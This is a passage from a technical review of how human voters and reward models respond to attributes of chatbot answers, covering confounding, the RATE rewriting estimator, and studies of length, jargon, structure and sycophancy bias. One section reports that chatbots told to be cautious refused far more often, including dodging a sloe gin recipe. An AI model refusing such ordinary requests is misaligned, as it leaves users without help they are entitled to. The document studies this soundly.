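People clearly reward what they ask for when the analysis uses perceived profiles, though even 0.93 is less than one point on the rating scale. They seem not to when it uses text features alone, probably because those features are poor measures of the qualities people ask for. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with how factual participants found an answer (0.01 in standardised units, compared with 0.09 for length), so people who value factuality can't be expected to reward a higher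 count.

The profiles have problems too. They describe a chatbot rather than the particular answer, and chatbots that did well on one attribute tended to do well on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92. But general quality doesn't explain the whole match, because the average $\gamma$ fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The profiles may also do better partly because they average many people's opinions, which reduces noise.

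More concrete statements were easier to connect to behaviour. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict this weight. Asking about length is therefore a better way than asking about informativeness to learn whether a user likes long answers.

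### What a reason can report

After each conversation, participants also rated reasons for their choice, such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". These ratings had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well participants thought the response did on the same attribute. In a regression that left out this perception, the ratings had an association of only 0.03 with the text feature meant to capture the attribute and 0.045 with length.

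Suppose a voter chooses a longer answer because it seems more informative, and the added words may have created that impression. "I chose it because it was informative" is then a true report of what the voter perceived, but it leaves out length. The voter has named a causal mediator between the feature and the vote. A tally of such reasons would put informativeness at the top and might omit length altogether, so it can't replace an analysis of the features.

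The figure of 0.55 may also overstate how well reasons describe choices. Participants rated the answer and their reasons at the same sitting, in nearly the same words, so some may have made the two sets of ratings match. People can also give convincing reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two answers and then justify their choice. On four trials each, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

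The experiment doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons, because not noticing a swap is partly a failure of memory and some justifications still matched the original choice. A study by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu recounts is closer to the problem of attribution. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. They described differences in the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

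### Aims that shape both the prompt and the vote

Differences between voters do more than blur an average if they also affect which answers people see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw this as a causal diagram. Write $C$ for the voter's aims or background, $X$ for the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ for the two answers, $R$ and $R'$ for the value the voter privately gives each answer, and $L$ for the vote:

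$$C\to X\to (Y,Y')\to (R,R')\to L,\qquad C\to (R,R'),\qquad X\to (R,R').$$

The prompt influences the answers, and the answers influence their values and so the vote. But $C$ affects both what the voter asks and what the voter likes, which makes it a confounder.

In their example of medical experts, who ask questions that draw jargon and also like jargon, the bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose that experts make up 20% of voters, and that jargon adds 1 to the log-odds for experts and subtracts 1 for everyone else. Experts write 80% of the prompts for which the two answers differ in jargon. The answer with more jargon then wins

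$$0.8\times 73.1\%+0.2\times 26.9\%=63.9\%$$

of the recorded votes. If all voters judged such pairs equally often, it would win 36.1%.

PRISM contains some evidence that people's traits influence both the topics they raise and the responses they prefer. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants brought up elections and travel more than younger ones, and that women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men. They also found disagreement between people who had asked the same question, such as whether God exists. This doesn't establish that the same traits influence both topics and preferences, so the size of the bias in PRISM is unknown. Adjusting for prompt length and conversation type left the variation in people's preference for response length almost unchanged, so those two factors don't explain it.

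Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied the problem on HH-RLHF, where one group of annotators judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness, each on its own type of prompt. They used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial votes, so that every pair had a judgement for both aims. This let them vary the share of training examples in which the aim matched the type of prompt. At 50%, the aim can't be predicted from the prompt, while at 100%, as in the original data, each group judges only its own type of prompt.

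They trained reward models that received the aim as an input. The basic model processed the aim together with the text. The adversarial model had a separate output for each aim, and its training discouraged it from summarizing the text in a way that would reveal the aim. The table gives their accuracy on new pairs.

| Aim matched prompt in training | Basic, matched pairs | Basic, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs |
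|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As matching increased, both models did better on matched pairs and worse on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen only the improvement. The adversarial method helped as long as some mismatched examples remained. It didn't help when there were none, because overlap had then failed completely. Ordinary votes are harder to analyze because the analyst has no record of what each voter wanted.

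### Randomising prompts and pairs

Assigning prompts to voters at random removes the arrow from $C$ to $X$. In the jargon example, experts would then judge 20% of the relevant pairs, and the win rate would be 36.1%. The average would still hide the disagreement between experts and everyone else, so researchers would need to record expertise and report the groups separately. Voters would also judge answers to questions they hadn't asked, and may care less about those answers or read them less closely.

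Another option is to let people write their own prompts but show every voter one answer with jargon and one without. If everyone votes equally often, experts again contribute 20% of the pairs. This design measures how much each group likes jargon in answers to its own questions, which is probably what a developer wants to know. It doesn't measure how experts would judge jargon in answers to other people's questions.

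Neither design isolates the effect of jargon if the answers with jargon are also more detailed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend generating pairs that differ in a single factor. They also suggest asking voters for reasons. Even if those reasons don't identify the features behind a vote, they may reveal the voter's aims well enough for an analyst to adjust for them. In PRISM, the importance that people gave to each reason was fairly consistent across their conversations, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between random halves, although some of that consistency reflects how people use a slider.

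## RATE: rewriting an answer twice to isolate one attribute

The regressions so far compare answers that chatbots happened to write, so they work only if some of those answers differ in one property and are otherwise alike. Researchers can instead rewrite an existing answer to produce the one they need for comparison. Reber and colleagues do this in RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. RATE estimates effects on a reward model's score rather than on human votes, so researchers who want to know what voters respond to have to show rewritten pairs to people.

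Using a reward model makes the problem easier in one respect, because it can score any version of an answer once researchers have the text.

### Effects on answers with and without the attribute

Let $R(x,y)$ be the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $W$ be 1 if the answer has the attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious way to measure the reward model's sensitivity to the attribute is to compare average scores, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method:

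$$\text{naive difference}=\mathbb{E}[R\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid W=0].$$

As with votes, this difference includes the effect of everything else that tends to accompany the attribute. To define a causal effect, let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of the same answer that differ only in the attribute. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))].$$

Reber and colleagues also define this average separately for each kind of answer:

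$$\text{ATT}=\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=1],$$
$$\text{ATU}=\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=0].$$

The effect on the treated (ATT) is how much the attribute changes the average score of answers that have it. The effect on the untreated (ATU) is how much adding the attribute would change the average score of answers that lack it. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of the two, weighted by the share of answers in each group.

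Suppose that 80% of the answers in a dataset are polite, that making them rude would lower their scores by 3 points on average, and that making the rude answers polite would raise their scores by only 1 point. The ATE is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points. A developer who wants to know the effect of making the rude answers polite should use the ATU, which is 1 point, because the ATE would greatly overstate the gain.

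### What goes wrong with one rewrite

Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite each answer, telling it to adjust the attribute and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o still makes some off-target changes, which are changes to anything besides that attribute. When it shortened one film review, for example, it also removed some stray HTML tags. A reward model that penalizes HTML tags would then score the shortened review higher for a reason unrelated to length.

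To show how much damage these changes can do, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to one review that started with a vowel, had GPT-4o rewrite it to start with a consonant, and then had GPT-4o rewrite the result to start with a vowel again.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
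| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of" | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o's first rewrite no longer starts with a vowel, but it also corrects the typos in the original. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for starting with a vowel, but the typos explain the difference. If we read scores as Bradley–Terry scores, as the usual way of training reward models implies, an effect of −2.0 would mean that the version starting with a vowel wins only 12% of the time. The second rewrite, made from the first, starts with a vowel and also has no typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the correct effect.

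### The estimator

RATE applies this second comparison to every answer. Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for the result of rewriting $y$ so that the attribute has the value $w$. The estimate for one answer is

$$\hat\tau=\begin{cases}R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-R(x,\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1,\\[4pt] R(x,\text{Re}(y,1))-R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0.\end{cases}$$

In both cases, RATE subtracts the score of a version without the attribute from the score of a version with it. GPT-4o wrote both versions, and RATE doesn't use the original answer's score. Averaging $\hat\tau$ over the original answers with the attribute estimates the ATT, over those without it the ATU, and over all of them the ATE.

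A second film review shows the other case. It began with "My girlfriend" and had no typos. GPT-4o changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend" to make it start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" to restore the consonant. Both rewrites made the girlfriend an ex, so this accidental change could not affect the comparison. They scored −5.2 and −5.1, for an estimate of −0.1.

The correction can also greatly change the estimated effect of length. Reber and colleagues print a random sample of eight answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, with the reward model ArmoRM's scores for each version. Comparing originals with single rewrites gives an average length effect of 0.019 for these eight answers, while RATE gives 0.002. Most of the scores are between 0.08 and 0.17, so the first effect would be sizeable. One answer, a cramped list of the advantages of solid-state drives, gained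 0.040 when GPT-4o lengthened it but lost only 0.010 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain probably came from the tidier layout, which the second rewrite kept. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect for the whole dataset.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE works under two assumptions. They treat an answer as a combination of the attribute $W$, other properties $Z$ that rewriting doesn't change (such as the topic), and properties $\xi$ that rewriting may change (such as punctuation).

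The first assumption is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o adds the attribute or removes it, the altered properties come from the same distribution:

$$\text{Re}(Y(W,Z,\xi),w)\overset{d}{=}Y(w,Z,\tilde\xi),\qquad \tilde\xi\sim P_{\text{Re}}\ \text{ for both } w=0 \text{ and } w=1.$$

The second assumption is that these properties add to the score without interacting with the attribute:

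$$\text{score}=f(x,W,Z)+g(x,\xi).$$

Here $g$ is the part of the score that comes from the properties rewriting may alter, and $f$ is the rest. The attribute may still interact with the properties that rewriting does not change. For example, a reward model could give higher scores to long answers on some topics and to short ones on others.

Take an answer that has the attribute, and let $\tilde\xi_1$ and $\tilde\xi_2$ be its altered properties after the first and second rewrites. RATE's estimate is

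$$\hat\tau=\big[f(x,1,z)+g(x,\tilde\xi_2)\big]-\big[f(x,0,z)+g(x,\tilde\xi_1)\big].$$

By the first assumption, $g(x,\tilde\xi_1)$ and $g(x,\tilde\xi_2)$ have the same average, so they cancel on average and leave

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau]=f(x,1,z)-f(x,0,z).$$

Under the second assumption, this is also the attribute's effect on the original answer, because two perfect versions of that answer would have the same $\xi$ and its contribution would cancel as well. A single rewrite leaves the term $g(x,\xi)-g(x,\tilde\xi_1)$, the difference between the contributions of the original's incidental properties and GPT-4o's, which is −2.0 in the typo example.

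By the theorem, RATE's estimates of all three effects are unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of answers $n$ halves the error. The theorem also requires bounded scores and a random sample that can include both kinds of answer.

The errors can cancel even when GPT-4o leaves some incidental properties unchanged. In another review full of typos, it corrected only the first sentence. The remaining typos were the same in both rewritten versions, so they didn't affect the comparison.

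### When the errors don't cancel

The first assumption fails if an off-target change depends on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute. Suppose GPT-4o adds bulleted lists whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. Every long version then has lists and every short version has none, so RATE attributes the whole effect of lists to length. Rewriting more answers, or rewriting each answer a third or fourth time, would not correct this error.

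A similar problem arose in the sentiment experiments, where one answer listed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" do. GPT-4o made the answer negative by changing "able to" to "unable to", and the second rewrite turned the list back into things the degree prepares a student for. The original scored 0.107, the first rewrite 0.039 and the second 0.109. The first rewrite also made the answer false and the second made it true again, so RATE's estimate of 0.070 mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of accuracy.

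GPT-4o can also delete material that it cannot restore. When it rewrote a list of five hit songs to be less helpful, it cut the answer to one sentence, "Here are some songs from the 2000s." The second rewrite was supposed to make the answer helpful again, but it only mentioned songs that the user "might enjoy exploring" and named none. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. RATE therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness as 0.009, though removing the songs had lowered the score by 0.043.

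The same problem appears in other answers. Reber and colleagues randomly sampled eight answers from their helpfulness experiment, seven of which were originally helpful. Making those seven unhelpful lowered ArmoRM's score by an average of 0.038, but RATE's average estimate for them is almost exactly zero. In one, GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking", then tried to make it more helpful by asking the user for more details. The sample is tiny, but it shows that RATE can badly understate the effect of an attribute that is easier to remove than to add.

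The errors can also accumulate if each rewrite moves the text a little further, for instance by making it more formal every time. If an answer started with the attribute, GPT-4o has rewritten the version with the attribute twice and the version without it once. The reverse holds if the answer started without the attribute. If the second rewrite adds 0.5 points, the estimated ATT will be 0.5 too high and the estimated ATU 0.5 too low. These errors cancel in the ATE if half of the answers started with the attribute, but if 80% did, the ATE is 0.3 points too high.

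The second assumption fails if the attribute's effect depends on something that GPT-4o changes. Suppose a reward model penalises long sentences by 2 points in text full of typos, where they are hard to follow, but not in clean text. GPT-4o corrects the typos in both rewrites, so RATE estimates an effect of zero. That is correct for the cleaned-up text, but long sentences lower the scores of the original answers by 2 points. The problem should matter less for answers from recent chatbots, which rarely contain typos, than for film reviews and Reddit comments.

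### Two tests with an effect near zero

Reber and colleagues could not check RATE directly on most attributes because nobody knows the true effect, so they set up two experiments in which they expected an effect near zero. The first extended the typo example to many IMDB film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, varied the percentage of words with typos, and scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX.

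As the percentage rose, the naive method and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. Producing both rounds of rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

Restricting the typos to one group makes this a hard test for single rewrites. If both groups had been the same size with the same number of typos, correcting them would have pushed the estimate down for reviews that started with a vowel and up for the others, and the two errors would have cancelled in the ATE. But in real data, an attribute often correlates with other properties that a rewrite might change, so researchers can't count on the errors cancelling.

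In the second experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that classifies text as positive or negative. Its output should depend on a review's sentiment and hardly at all on its length. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. At first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. By the end, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

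The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly because long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The single rewrite gave estimates near zero that drifted downwards, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero throughout. The final dataset had no long negative reviews, so overlap failed completely and a regression could not have separated length from sentiment. RATE can still estimate the effect because GPT-4o writes the missing reviews.

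Both experiments test RATE under favorable conditions, however. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever letter it is aiming for, so the first assumption roughly holds. The true effects are also close to zero, so an estimator that always gave zero would have passed both experiments. They show that RATE can avoid finding an effect where none exists, but not that it measures a real effect accurately.

A third experiment comes closer to testing a real effect. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the single-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant and RATE's two-rewrite estimate was steadier still. This is good evidence that RATE isn't sensitive to the correlation. But an estimate could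 be equally steady at half the true effect, and this is a real possibility for helpfulness because the second rewrite often failed to restore it.

### Length bias in reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the naive method on several reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a standard test. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could plot models with different scales on one chart. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mostly a product of naive evaluation.

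NCSOFT, a Korean company, designed its model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a bias towards length. RATE suggests that the improvement on length was smaller than the naive figures indicate, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on the naive figures could therefore overestimate how much they had reduced the length bias, which was small to begin with, and miss a new bias against complexity.

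The small length effects reflect only the isolated effect of length, provided GPT-4o follows its instructions to change nothing else. A reward model can give long answers higher scores because they are more informative, even if extra words alone don't change its scores. GPT-4o may also cut material from a long answer and fail to restore it in the second rewrite, as happened with helpfulness, which would make the estimate smaller. A rewrite that adds detail along with the words would make it larger.

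Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later found, in *One Bias After Another*, that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Their results don't directly contradict RATE's, because they tested different models, mostly on reasoning and knowledge questions with right answers. But RATE's results come from a few older models, so they don't show that length bias was always an illusion.

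RATE can only test attributes that somebody has already thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that one leading reward model often preferred answers with redundant spacing. Few researchers would think to test for that, and a rewriting model would probably remove the extra spacing without being instructed to.

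Rewriting can also test explanations of a reward model's choices. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o which behaviours had led FsfairX to prefer one answer to another, then tried adding each behaviour to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. Only 35.6% of GPT-4o's suggestions changed the score in the expected direction both times. An explainer they trained on the results of such tests reached 48.4%. These tests use single rewrites, so off-target changes could have made some suggestions look better or worse than they were. Adding a behaviour the trained explainer suggested raised the score 65.3% of the time, while removing one lowered it only 58.6% of the time. Rewriting would produce such a gap if it tended to raise scores whatever the instruction. Even so, the low success rates suggest that many plausible explanations are wrong.

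RATE estimates an average effect, while *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find edits that flip a reward model's preference in one particular comparison.

### The instruction defines the attribute

A researcher can ask GPT-4o to make an answer "more helpful", or to make it more helpful by adding relevant information or clarification. Reber and colleagues point out that these instructions produce different rewrites and so measure different attributes. Given the first instruction, GPT-4o might add a friendly opening, answer the question more directly or add an example. The estimated effect is then an average over whichever changes it made, and another rewriting model might make different ones. The second instruction is narrower, so its result is easier to interpret, but it does not cover everything people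 mean by helpfulness.

"Starting breastfeeding" was vague in the same way, and Reber and colleagues, citing Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016), note that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable. RATE has an advantage here over most observational studies because researchers can publish the instruction and read every rewrite to see what changed.

Instructions about length also vary in how much they specify. Reber and colleagues ask only for a longer or shorter answer. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study the biases of automatic judges, shortens a Yelp review by telling the rewriting model to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. Because Reber and colleagues' instruction allows GPT-4o to drop facts, *VoirDire*'s measures something much closer to pure wordiness. *VoirDire* also accepts only pairs that pass checks on what must stay the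 same, such as limits on length and on how many words may change. These checks could be combined with RATE's second rewrite, but discarding the pairs that fail would change which answers the estimate describes.

Reber and colleagues recommend repeatedly generating rewrites, reading them and improving the instruction. For example, when an answer took the form of a question, GPT-4o often answered the question instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. Researchers should do this before they look at the scores, so that they can't keep adjusting the wording until the effect matches their expectations.

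For some answers, no wording would help because the attribute doesn't apply. When a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, the original answer was a question about whether the clothes should be the same size or perfectly square. That question has no particular sentiment, but after two rewrites the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by eye and tried to use only datasets in which the attribute consistently made sense.

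## Rewritten answers judged by people

RATE measures how reward models score rewritten answers, and people may judge them differently. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of answers and showed the pairs to both people and models. They tested five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

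### The pairs and the judges

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to have more of the attribute, and then rewrote the result to have less. People and models compared the two rewrites. RATE removes the attribute first when an answer already has it, but Bharadwaj and colleagues always added it first. The version with less of the attribute was therefore always rewritten once more than the other, so any drift from the extra rewrite cannot average out.

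Each attribute had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single English sentences from Chatbot Arena. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so those questions were generated, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions for vagueness were about research on language processing.

Three people judged each pair, choosing one answer or a tie, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the judges were recruited through Prolific from the United States and the United Kingdom. They were instructed to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than a typical visitor to Arena. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers. They knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague version, so that result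 is weak evidence about ordinary voters.

The models were four reward models and three general language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Skew and miscalibration

Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share in which a model disagrees with the majority of people. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the attribute in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

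$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N m_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |m_i-h_i|.$$

The skew for people uses $h_i$ in place of $m_i$. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them about every pair. For example, if both prefer the longer version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, each has a skew of 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

The table gives the skew for three attributes, with the reward models' results averaged. The percentages for people leave out pairs without a clear majority, so the 33.7% for length is 30 pairs out of 89.

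| Attribute | People | 95% interval for people | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 83–96% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 24–44% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 13–29% | 47.5% |

People and reward models both strongly preferred structured answers. People rejected the longer version about two times in three and the version with more jargon about four times in five, while the reward models slightly favoured length and showed almost no preference on jargon. The reward models also chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than the researchers did, but people chose the more sycophantic answer more often than the reward models did.

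The LLM judges also tended to favour the versions with more of these attributes, and they often disagreed with people. Their results aren't fully comparable with those of the reward models, because the judges compared the two answers directly and could declare a tie, while a reward model scores each answer separately and almost never produces a tie.

The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five attributes. It was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, but two judges who each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, regardless of the pair, would disagree on only 18.8% of pairs. For jargon, the same calculation gives 48.5%, and the actual figure was above 50%, so knowing which jargon-filled answers the reward models preferred did not help predict which ones people preferred.

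### How much 100 pairs can show

A percentage $p$ from $n$ independent pairs has a 95% interval of about

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±9.8 points for 100 pairs, ±4.9 for 400 and ±3.1 for 1,000. The human results for structure, length and jargon differ from 50% by more than this margin, but many of the effects in earlier sections were much smaller. In the French data, an answer one standard deviation ahead on bold text won about 52.6% of otherwise even contests. Researchers would need about 2,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

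The interval matters even more when comparing models. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which an answer with the unwanted attribute always lost. This lowered miscalibration for length by 3.4 points, with an interval from a 17.8-point fall to an 11.0-point rise. Miscalibration fell by 17.0 points for jargon and 22.7 for vagueness, and both intervals exclude zero. These intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the results before and after retraining came from separate samples, when the pairs were the same.

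Having three people judge each pair helps less than having 300 people judge 300 different pairs, which would give ±5.7 points. How much less depends on how often people agree, and on length they hardly agreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, which works out to unanimous verdicts on 14 of 89 pairs, or 16%. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, although the comparison is inexact because the judges could also choose a tie.

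Majority voting also makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each of three judges independently had a 61% chance of choosing the shorter version, the majority would choose it in 66% of pairs, and a second panel of three such judges would disagree with the first on about 45% of pairs. A reward model's miscalibration on length therefore includes a lot of disagreement among people, so no model could reduce it to zero.

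### What the rewrites changed

People's dislike of the longer versions seems to contradict the positive length coefficients from Arena and compar:IA. But in the paper's example, about the benefits of exercise, the two versions differ in much more than length. The short version has ten words and lists three benefits. The long one has 41 words and adds jogging and cycling as examples, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, and a mention of the hormone cortisol. It also changes stronger muscles to "muscular fortification". A person who rejected the long version could have been reacting to the length, the jargon or the tangled sentence, and might have liked the added detail.

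When GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, it seems to have both added information and inflated the wording. Its first answer, written "in the most helpful way", was probably long enough already. The result is good evidence that telling a model to lengthen such answers makes them less popular, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer 100 words to 50, or a longer answer that uses the space well. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' preferences shifted towards documents that Claude had lengthened, perhaps because those contained more analysis.

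The other attributes have similar problems. For jargon, the second rewrite had to use language a non-expert could easily understand, so people chose between technical and simplified prose, with nothing in between. For vagueness, the printed example compares a bulleted list of broad topics with a few paragraphs of specific prose. The reward models scored the list higher, but they also scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so the list's formatting may explain its higher score.

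The paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing sycophancy, word for word, where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake. If GPT-4o did receive the sycophancy instruction, it was not told to remove the lists, and the 89.5% would be hard to interpret.

### Who chose the answers in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. Chosen answers also tended to contain more jargon, though people rejected jargon in the experiment.

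Confounding could explain the reversal for jargon if people chose knowledgeable answers for their content and those answers happened to use technical terms. But this explanation assumes that the same sort of judge made both sets of choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the chosen answers in the training data as human-chosen, but most were not chosen by people.

The data come from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*:

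| How the collection decided which answer was better | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10.4% |
| A rule about refusals, applied to labelled answers | 6,709 | 8.2% |
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 8.8% |

The rule in the third row preferred a refusal for harmful prompts and a proper answer for the rest. Liu and colleagues list the annotators for these pairs as human, but nobody compared the two answers and picked a favourite. The reward models used a later version of the collection with 77,016 pairs, according to a copy of its description on the data site 五号数据雷达 (2024). That version omits 4,957 of ArmoRM's pairs, but ArmoRM still accounts for about 71% of the total.

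The 65.5% therefore mainly describes ArmoRM's scores. The questions also differ, because half of the ArmoRM pairs are mathematics problems. A jargon-heavy answer to a mathematics problem might just be the one that uses the right terms.

This also affects the paper's headline comparison. Averaged across the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by a strong reward model. When every pair contains one answer with more of the attribute and one with less, this correlation should equal twice the skew minus 1. The averages then correspond to people choosing the altered version 44% of the time and the reward model choosing it 68% of the time. For length, however, people's skew of 33.7% would give −0.33, but the paper reports −0.09, so at least that correlation must come from a different calculation. The average for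 people also combines a strong liking for structure with a strong dislike of jargon, so it doesn't describe either preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training magnifies weak patterns in human preferences into strong biases. The reward models do differ from people, but their training data included so few human choices that they may have just learned ArmoRM's preferences. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found strong preferences for lists, bold text, links and emoji in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models, so people and models may have similar preferences, at least for formatting.

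### Generating a new answer instead of editing one

Researchers can also vary an attribute by telling a chatbot how to write before it answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied assertiveness and complexity by adding a hidden instruction to each prompt, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Five chatbots wrote 1,500 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of people rated the answers' overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked a smaller sample for errors themselves.

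| Instruction | Answers in which the crowd found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those answers (24.6%) as in the cautious ones (12.5%). The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so this difference could be chance. The evidence that the crowd missed most errors is much stronger.

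If people trust confident answers more, a regression that controls for people's accuracy ratings will understate the effect of assertiveness, as in the earlier example of fluency. Hosking and colleagues found a related problem. When they showed people an answer to the wrong question, people marked it down for factual errors as well as for relevance, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer false.

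Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. Comparing ratings across instructions gives better causal evidence, because the researchers set the instructions. Answers written under instructions to be cautious got the lowest quality ratings, and those written to be assertive or complex scored slightly above normal.

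But the instruction to be cautious changed much more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one chatbot said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main error analysis, but this makes the groups less comparable, because the remaining cautious answers cover only the requests that the chatbots didn't refuse. People also rated answers in simple language as less assertive, so the two attributes were not independent.

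Generating new answers therefore estimates the effect of giving the instruction, including everything the chatbot changes in response. This is the effect a developer wants to know when choosing a hidden instruction for a chatbot. Editing is better for testing whether voters reward a confident tone, because it can keep the recipe and change only the wording around it. However, editing may produce text that no chatbot would normally write.

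### Randomising several attributes at once

Conjoint analysis, which marketing researchers have used since the 1970s, separates the effects of attributes that tend to change together. People choose between two options, such as products or political candidates, that differ in several randomly assigned attributes. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out what researchers can infer about causes from these choices. They call attributes "aliased" if an experiment changes them together. An earlier study of attitudes to immigration had varied an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so researchers couldn't tell which of them mattered. Length, detail and jargon are aliased in the same way in the exercise example.

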